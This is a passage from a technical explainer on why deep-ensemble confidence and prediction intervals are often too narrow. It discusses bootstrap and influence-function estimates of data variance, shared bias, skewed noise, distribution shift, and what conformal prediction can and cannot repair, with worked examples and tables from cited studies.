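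The interval widths don't fit the theory as well. If both methods estimated the same V, four resamples would give intervals about 11% narrower than four batches. But the cheap bootstrap's intervals were 25% to 56% wider than batching's for the sum of sines, and about three to five times as wide for the second function. This is probably because, as in the naive bootstrap, each resample has fewer distinct examples than the original dataset, which changes the trained network's predictions in ways that don't reflect sampling variation.

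The choice of penalty also makes the theory harder to apply. The theory's large-sample result assumes a constant penalty, which makes the interval target a smoothed version of f(x) instead of f(x) itself. Huang and colleagues make the difference negligible by setting the penalty's strength to 10⁻¹⁰, but with so weak a penalty, the result probably needs far more than 1,024 examples to hold. Batching's interval for two inputs did shrink by close to the predicted factor of √8, from 0.0437 to 0.0152, when the data grew eightfold.

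### Data with almost no noise

The labels in both simulated tasks had noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. For two inputs and 128 examples, the width of batching's interval implies a standard error of about 0.0075, more than seven times the noise in a single label. Even if a network copied one noisy label, label noise would account for less than 2% of the corresponding variance. Nearly all of the data variance in this test must therefore come from the random placement of the inputs, whereas the regression benchmarks where the plain ensemble did poorly had noisy labels.

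The function is also nearly linear over such a small range. An ordinary linear regression would estimate its value at the test point to within about 0.0005, while the 95% interval from batching extends 0.022 on either side. The test point is at the centre of the inputs, where prediction is easiest.

The three real datasets do not fill this gap, because Huang and colleagues do not state how much noise they added. The recorded label used as the true value also contains measurement error, which no amount of training data would reveal. Batching's intervals covered that label in 598 of 600 repetitions, so they were very wide for 95% intervals.

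The networks were also unusually wide, with 32 neurons per training example in each hidden layer, up to 32,768. At that ratio, a dataset of 100,000 examples would need layers of 3.2 million neurons. Training used the whole dataset at every step. Most people instead train on small random batches, whose order adds randomness that the auxiliary network was not designed to remove.

#### The missing ensemble interval

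The experiments include deep ensembles only as a baseline for prediction error, in the appendix as well as in the main results. Dropout is the only rival for intervals. The prediction errors nevertheless allow a check on whether the subtraction works. If the PNC predictor removes all of T, the gap between its squared error and that of a single network estimates T, and a five-member ensemble should have the PNC error plus a fifth of the gap. The errors below are for the sum of sines with 1,024 examples, in units of 10⁻⁴:

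| Inputs | One network | PNC predictor | Five-member ensemble, predicted | Five-member ensemble, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 8.54 | 2.02 | 3.32 | 3.79 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 7.44 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

The agreement is good, given that each measurement averages only ten repetitions. At these widths, two networks seem to predict about as well as a very large ensemble.

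Because the PNC error consists of V, bias and a little noise, the same numbers imply that V averages at most 0.15 to 0.31 times T. That is below the break-even ratio of 0.6, so the undivided spread of a plain five-member ensemble would probably have given wide enough intervals here as well. With 128 examples the upper limit on V is 1.2 to 2 times T, which is above 0.6 and so leaves the question open. A test on noisy data that includes a plain ensemble would show whether the more complex method is needed.

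### The cheap bootstrap on an actual ensemble

Lam adapted the cheap bootstrap to ensembles directly, without an auxiliary network. The user trains one ensemble on the original data and another of the same size on each resample. Given the data, the average of a resampled ensemble has variance V + T/M, which is also the variance of the original ensemble's error. The standard deviation S of the resampled averages around their own mean is therefore the right yardstick:

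interval = original average ± t × S

Here t has R − 1 degrees of freedom, so the method needs at least two resamples. With five members and four resamples, it takes 25 networks.

Measuring the shifts from the original ensemble works with a single resample, but the shift and the original ensemble's error are then not independent, because both include that ensemble's seed noise. The shift also has a larger variance than the error. In the running example, with V = 4, T = 2.5 and five members, the error of the original average has variance 4.5, while the shift to a resampled ensemble has variance 5 because both ensembles contribute seed noise. Lam handles this by simulating the multiplier for the worst possible mix of data and training variance, which makes the interval conservative.

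The direct test used 200 examples with 16 inputs each. The true function was the sum of the inputs, and the noise had a variance of 1, slightly less than the variance of the function. This is a much noisier task than those of Huang and colleagues. Lam trained five-member ensembles, built intervals at the point where the true value is 8, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Box plots show that the interval widths level off at about three or four resamples, but Lam did not report how often the intervals contained 8. A second test, on Boston house prices, also reports only widths, and the true values there are unknown.

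The closest evidence on coverage comes from a queueing simulation with the same two-layer structure, with simulation runs in place of networks. Over 1,000 repetitions, the version centred on the original estimate covered the true waiting time 95% to 96% of the time, and the other version 93% to 94%. Those estimates averaged 50 runs, and in Lam's proof the number of runs can grow in proportion to the data. An ensemble usually stays at five members, and its networks lose accuracy when trained on resampled data, which may not happen with a queueing simulation.

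### Influence functions instead of retraining

It is possible to estimate V without refitting anything. The influence of an example is the rate at which a prediction changes when that example gains a little weight at the expense of the others. Averaging the squared influences over the n examples and dividing by n gives an estimate of V, which statisticians call the infinitesimal jackknife:

V̂ = (1/n²) Σ influenceᵢ²

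For the mean of 25 measurements with noise variance 1, the influence of a measurement is its difference from the average. The expected value of V̂ is then 24/625 ≈ 0.038, slightly below the correct value of 0.04.

The usual way to calculate influences in a model with many parameters assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so the results can be unreliable. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, derived the influences from the wide-network kernel, which does not require that assumption. The 2023 paper adds a proof that the estimate converges to the right value if the targets are bounded. The method is hard to scale because the user must compute and invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. For 100,000 examples the matrix has ten billion entries, so Huang and colleagues recommend batching for large datasets.

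Like the sandwich formula, the method also gives almost no variance when a network fits every label exactly.

Jain and Bates tried influence functions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained one small convolutional network and computed each example's influence on the weights of its last two layers. They then used these influences to approximate 100 networks trained on randomly reweighted data, and measured how much the approximate networks disagreed. These uncertainty estimates correlated with those from Monte Carlo dropout but were about ten times smaller.

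Jain and Bates suggest that the estimates are small because they come from a single trained network and so miss the variation between seeds. This fits their result on CIFAR-10, where the part due to resampling was about a ninth of the part due to seeds. If their explanation is right, the influence functions may have measured V correctly, and the mistake would be to compare V with an estimate of the whole epistemic uncertainty. But freezing the earlier layers or fitting the labels almost exactly would also shrink the estimates, and dropout is an unreliable standard. Retraining the network on some of the reweighted datasets would distinguish between these explanations.

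## Other reasons an ensemble's intervals are too narrow

An interval can have low coverage for reasons other than leaving out the data variance. In the held-out study by Kompa and colleagues, most of the shortfall came from leaving out the noise. A confidence interval can also have the right width and still miss f(x) because it is centred in the wrong place.

### Bias shared by every member

Suppose ensembles trained on different sets of cylinders predict 42 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, for the recipe whose true mean strength is 40. The bias is 2, or one standard error. A 95% interval of the correct width extends 3.92 on either side of the prediction, so it contains 40 only when the prediction falls between 36.08 and 43.92, which happens 83% of the time. An unbiased five-member ensemble whose data variance is twice its training variance also has 83% coverage, so you cannot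 distinguish the two faults by coverage alone.

A bias of half a standard error lowers coverage to 92%, and a bias of two standard errors lowers it to 48%. If more data reduced the standard deviation in the example from 2 to 1 and the bias stayed at 2, coverage would drop from 83% to 48%.

Adding members does not reveal the bias, and a bootstrap usually doesn't either. Suppose f(x) = x², 100 inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the model can fit only straight lines. The best line is flat at a height of 1/3. Every member fits this same line, so the spread is zero. A parametric bootstrap simulates new targets around the line, and the refitted lines vary around 1/3 with a standard error of about 0.06. The interval at x = 0 runs from about 0.22 to 0.45, far from the true value of 0. The bootstrap gives no hint of the bias here, but it can when the bias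 comes from a penalty that pulls predictions towards a fixed value, because refitting pulls them further the same way.

The same problem occurs on real benchmarks. Sluijterman and colleagues found that predictions were often biased among the first 28 test inputs. At one of the biased Boston inputs described earlier, a network's errors still formed a bell curve, but its centre was far from zero. Retraining on simulated targets estimates the width of this curve, but not how far its centre is from zero.

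Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, found a similar limit in particle physics. They trained networks on about 777,000 exact values to predict scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. Networks with one hidden layer of 32 units overestimated the amplitude at about 55% of the test points, and their positive relative errors added up to roughly three times the negative ones. The ensemble average had the same bias as each member, and ten times more training did not help. With three layers of 128 units, the positive and negative errors nearly balanced.

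Bahl and colleagues increased their ensemble to as many as 128 members, and the average relative error fell, then levelled off at about 0.005%. They attribute the remaining error to bias. Data variance would also make the error level off, since averaging members does not reduce it either. Bias is the more likely cause here because the training set was very large and the targets had no noise, but the levelling-off alone would not show which was responsible.

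### Bias that the network reports as noise

Jiménez and colleagues argue that bias is part of epistemic uncertainty and that existing estimates leave it out. They divide bias into two parts. Approximation error arises when no setting of the weights can reproduce f(x), as with the straight line above, and is negligible for sufficiently flexible networks. Estimation bias arises because training on limited data requires regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from following its training labels too closely, such as a penalty on large weights, early stopping or dropout.

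Regularisation makes predictions depend less on which cylinders are in the training set. This lowers the variance, but it also pulls the average prediction away from f(x). An uncertainty estimate based only on variance therefore shrinks, even where the predictions get worse.

The missing error often reappears as noise. Because a network's variance output learns the average squared miss, its expected value is:

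fitted noise variance ≈ (f(x) − μ(x))² + σ²(x)

If the predicted mean for the concrete recipe is off by 3 and the true noise variance is 16, the network learns a noise variance of about 25. Its prediction interval for the next cylinder is then roughly right, but the learned noise variance includes 9 units of squared error that more data could reduce. The formula assumes that the network does not overfit. Overfitting would make the learned variance too small.

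Jiménez and colleagues measured both errors on their synthetic task with the rapidly oscillating function. The first row of the table covers the 200 networks in their reference distribution.

| Method | Bias, 100 examples | Error in noise estimate, 100 examples | Bias, 500 examples | Error in noise estimate, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.084 | 0.248 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.235 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
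| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.125 | 0.239 | 0.085 | 0.131 |

The deep ensemble's bias is more than 1.5 times the square root of its average spread at both training set sizes (0.084 and 0.063), so bias matters at least as much as the ensemble's variance. In the oscillating region, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrank as the training set grew, even though its predictions there were still wrong.

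The link between bias and the noise estimate is less clear in these averages. With 100 examples, the reference has the smallest bias but the largest error in the noise estimate. Part of that error probably comes from the other side of the input range, where the noise is large and 100 examples are too few to measure it well. Comparing regions gives better evidence of the link, since the noise estimates were furthest from the truth where the bias was high.

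On the taxi data, the effect was tiny on average. The ensemble's noise variance was 0.1222, against a benchmark of 0.1218. The gap was larger on the trips with the most bias. The benchmark came from five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips, so it counts any bias those networks share as true noise.

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, comparing several methods, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. Treating them as lower bounds suits a single network better than an ensemble's average. On the taxi trips, the undivided spread was larger than the variance of a five-network average, so it was a lower bound on the average's reducible uncertainty only if bias added at least the difference.

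A few held-out observations are also not enough to check for bias. If the engineer breaks 16 more cylinders of one recipe, their average strength has a standard error of 4/√16 = 1, which is small enough to reveal that the ensemble is off by 3. But the test does not show whether an ensemble trained on different data would make the same error.

### Noise that is not normal

The usual intervals assume normally distributed noise. In the earlier Boston checks, Sluijterman and colleagues drew heavy-tailed noise from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and skewed noise from a gamma distribution in which most values lie near zero and a few are very large. They scaled both to the same variance as the normal noise. The table shows how far the coverage of the 90% confidence intervals typically deviated from 90%.

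| Noise | Deviation, plain ensemble | Deviation, corrected | Average width, plain ensemble | Average width, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 points | 25 points | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| t distribution | 31 points | 25 points | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Gamma distribution | 35 points | 31 points | 7.6 | 8.1 |

Heavy tails probably matter so little because a prediction depends on many noisy labels, and averaging tends to make their combined error closer to normally distributed. The skewed noise did more harm even though it made the intervals much wider. Sluijterman and colleagues conclude that the shape of the noise matters much less than a large bias.

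Even the damage from the skewed noise may be partly due to bias. The gamma distribution has a mean of 0.32, and the published formula for the simulated targets does not subtract it. If the simulation followed that formula, the targets were on average 0.32 noise standard deviations above f(x), and the networks learned a function that was too high.

A prediction interval depends more on the shape of the noise, because it must contain a single new observation, and the noise in one observation doesn't average out. The prediction intervals also lost their calibration under the gamma noise.

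### Inputs unlike the training data

The coverage calculations so far assume that new inputs resemble the training inputs. Ensemble members often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, but they are not trained to compare a new input with the training inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the assumptions behind the intervals fail where there is little data.

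*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested a five-member ensemble that predicts the air pressure on a car's surface. All the training cars had sloping rear ends. The relative error was 21% on unseen cars of that type and 28% on estate cars, about a third higher. Intervals adjusted to cover exactly 95% on the first type would cover only about 85% on estate cars if the errors were normally distributed and the members disagreed no more than before. The members may disagree more on estate cars, but the user can check that only with data on those cars.

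### Applied failures with several possible causes

Applied studies usually find only that the intervals were too narrow, but *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) also changed one part of the ensemble at a time. The simulator predicts a walking robot's motion step by step. It has five output branches on one shared network, so 89% of each member's parameters are shared with the others. One step ahead, the released model's squared error was 174 times what the ensemble's spread implied. After 100 steps, five fully independent networks were twice as well calibrated as the released model but still far too confident.

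The released simulator also fed the average prediction back to every branch at each step, which kept their histories identical. Letting each branch continue from its own predictions raised coverage after 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. Shared parameters and shared histories are both unrelated to data variance.

The crash benchmark described earlier, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, offers no such separation. Its ensemble predicted the movement of a point on the bumper beam with an average error of 2.89%, compared with 4.50% for Monte Carlo dropout. But the ensemble's bands missed the true movement more than half the time, while the dropout bands, almost twice as wide, covered it every time. Nine of the ensemble's ten members had test errors of 2.45% to 2.50%, and the tenth had 6.69%.

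The study attributes the failure to a bias that the members shared, although data variance from their 85 shared training crashes could also explain it. Distribution shift is a third candidate, because the study gives a range of 1.4 to 2.6 mm for the thickness of one steel part, and three of the five test crashes lie outside it:

| Thickness (mm) | Average error of members | Coverage | Average band width (mm) |
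|---|---|---|---|
| 1.699 | 2.37% | 5% | 2.4 |
| 1.999 | 2.50% | 6% | 3.7 |
| 2.618 | 3.56% | 65% | 10.0 |
| 2.773 | 3.06% | 67% | 11.1 |
| 2.788 | 2.97% | 67% | 11.1 |

Coverage was by far the worst on the two crashes inside the range, so distribution shift cannot explain the worst failures. The badly trained member widened the bands mainly on the three crashes outside the range.

Training a second ensemble on new data would separate bias from data variance. One simulated crash takes about 15 minutes on a desktop computer, so another 85 would take about 21 hours. If the second ensemble made the same error as the first, most of that error would be bias. If the two ensembles' predictions differed from each other by about as much as each differed from the truth, data variance would be the better explanation.

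### What conformal prediction repairs

Conformal prediction corrects the coverage of prediction intervals regardless of why the coverage was wrong. In its simplest form, the engineer holds back 99 cylinders from training, computes the absolute error of the prediction for each one, and takes the 95th smallest. If that error is 9.8, every new interval is the prediction ± 9.8. When the new cylinder comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 at most 5% of the time.

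This argument makes no assumption about the model or the noise. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) explains that coverage holds whatever the quality of the fitted model, and that a poor model only makes the intervals longer. An ensemble with a large bias and one with a large data variance would both get intervals with the right coverage. The figure of 9.8 could come from noise of variance 16 plus an estimation variance of 9, or equally from noise of variance 25 and a perfect estimate.

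Coverage is also guaranteed only on average over inputs, so whole groups, such as one type of patient, may get poor intervals (*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, 2019). Guaranteeing coverage at every input for any distribution would require intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point of a continuous input space.

A simpler repair is to multiply the ensemble's standard deviation by a constant chosen to match its errors on held-out data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* does this and gets coverage close to the target on new cars of the familiar type. With noisy data, the rescaled standard deviation includes the noise as well as the error in the ensemble's average. In the running example, a five-member ensemble has an expected variance of 2, while its squared error on a new cylinder averages 20.5, of which 16 is noise and 4.5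 is error in the ensemble's average. The constant is √(20.5/2) = 3.2, and the rescaled standard deviation is 4.5. That is correct for new cylinders but more than twice the actual standard error of the ensemble's average, 2.1.

Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, widen prediction intervals to account for estimation error. They choose a grid of possible target values and train one network per grid value to estimate the probability that the target falls below it. One version of the interval runs from the largest grid value with an estimated probability of at most 2.5% to the smallest with at least 97.5%. Rounding outwards to the grid makes the interval a little wider, but the extra width depends mainly on the grid spacing, so it does not measure the data variance. The guarantee is mostly for large samples and applies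 to new observations, not f(x).

### Why the true function is harder to cover

We can use held-out data to check prediction intervals but not confidence intervals. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) examines whether a confidence interval could still be valid for every distribution and also shrink with more data.

For continuous inputs, an interval guaranteed to contain the true mean at a stated rate, whatever the data distribution, cannot become narrower than the noise allows. Lee and Barber (2021) explain in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that any such interval must also contain a new observation at that rate. If an engineer has tested each recipe once and one cylinder broke at 45, the true mean could be 45 with no noise or 40 with noise of 5, and the method has to allow for both.

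Repeated measurements resolve the ambiguity. Lee and Barber prove that with n observations of inputs that take M equally likely values, the shortest valid interval can shrink in proportion to M^(1/4)/√n, provided M is much smaller than n². With 10,000 possible recipes and 1,000 cylinders, about 50 pairs of cylinders share a recipe, enough to begin separating noise from error in the fitted function. With far more than a million recipes, there would be almost no such pairs.

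Otherwise the interval needs an assumption, such as a known degree of smoothness for f(x). *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) traces the difficulty to the bias of a regression estimate, which is hard to measure. The methods that add data variance to an ensemble avoid the impossibility result by assuming that this bias is negligible, but that assumption failed at some of the Boston inputs.

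Simulations without noise are an exception, because each held-out value is f(x) itself. For the bumper beam, conformal intervals for the movement at one chosen moment would cover the true value 95% of the time, averaged over new designs from the same source, but would need at least 19 held-out crashes, or about five hours of simulation. These wider intervals would not show whether the ensemble's members missed because of bias or because of the 85 crashes they trained on.
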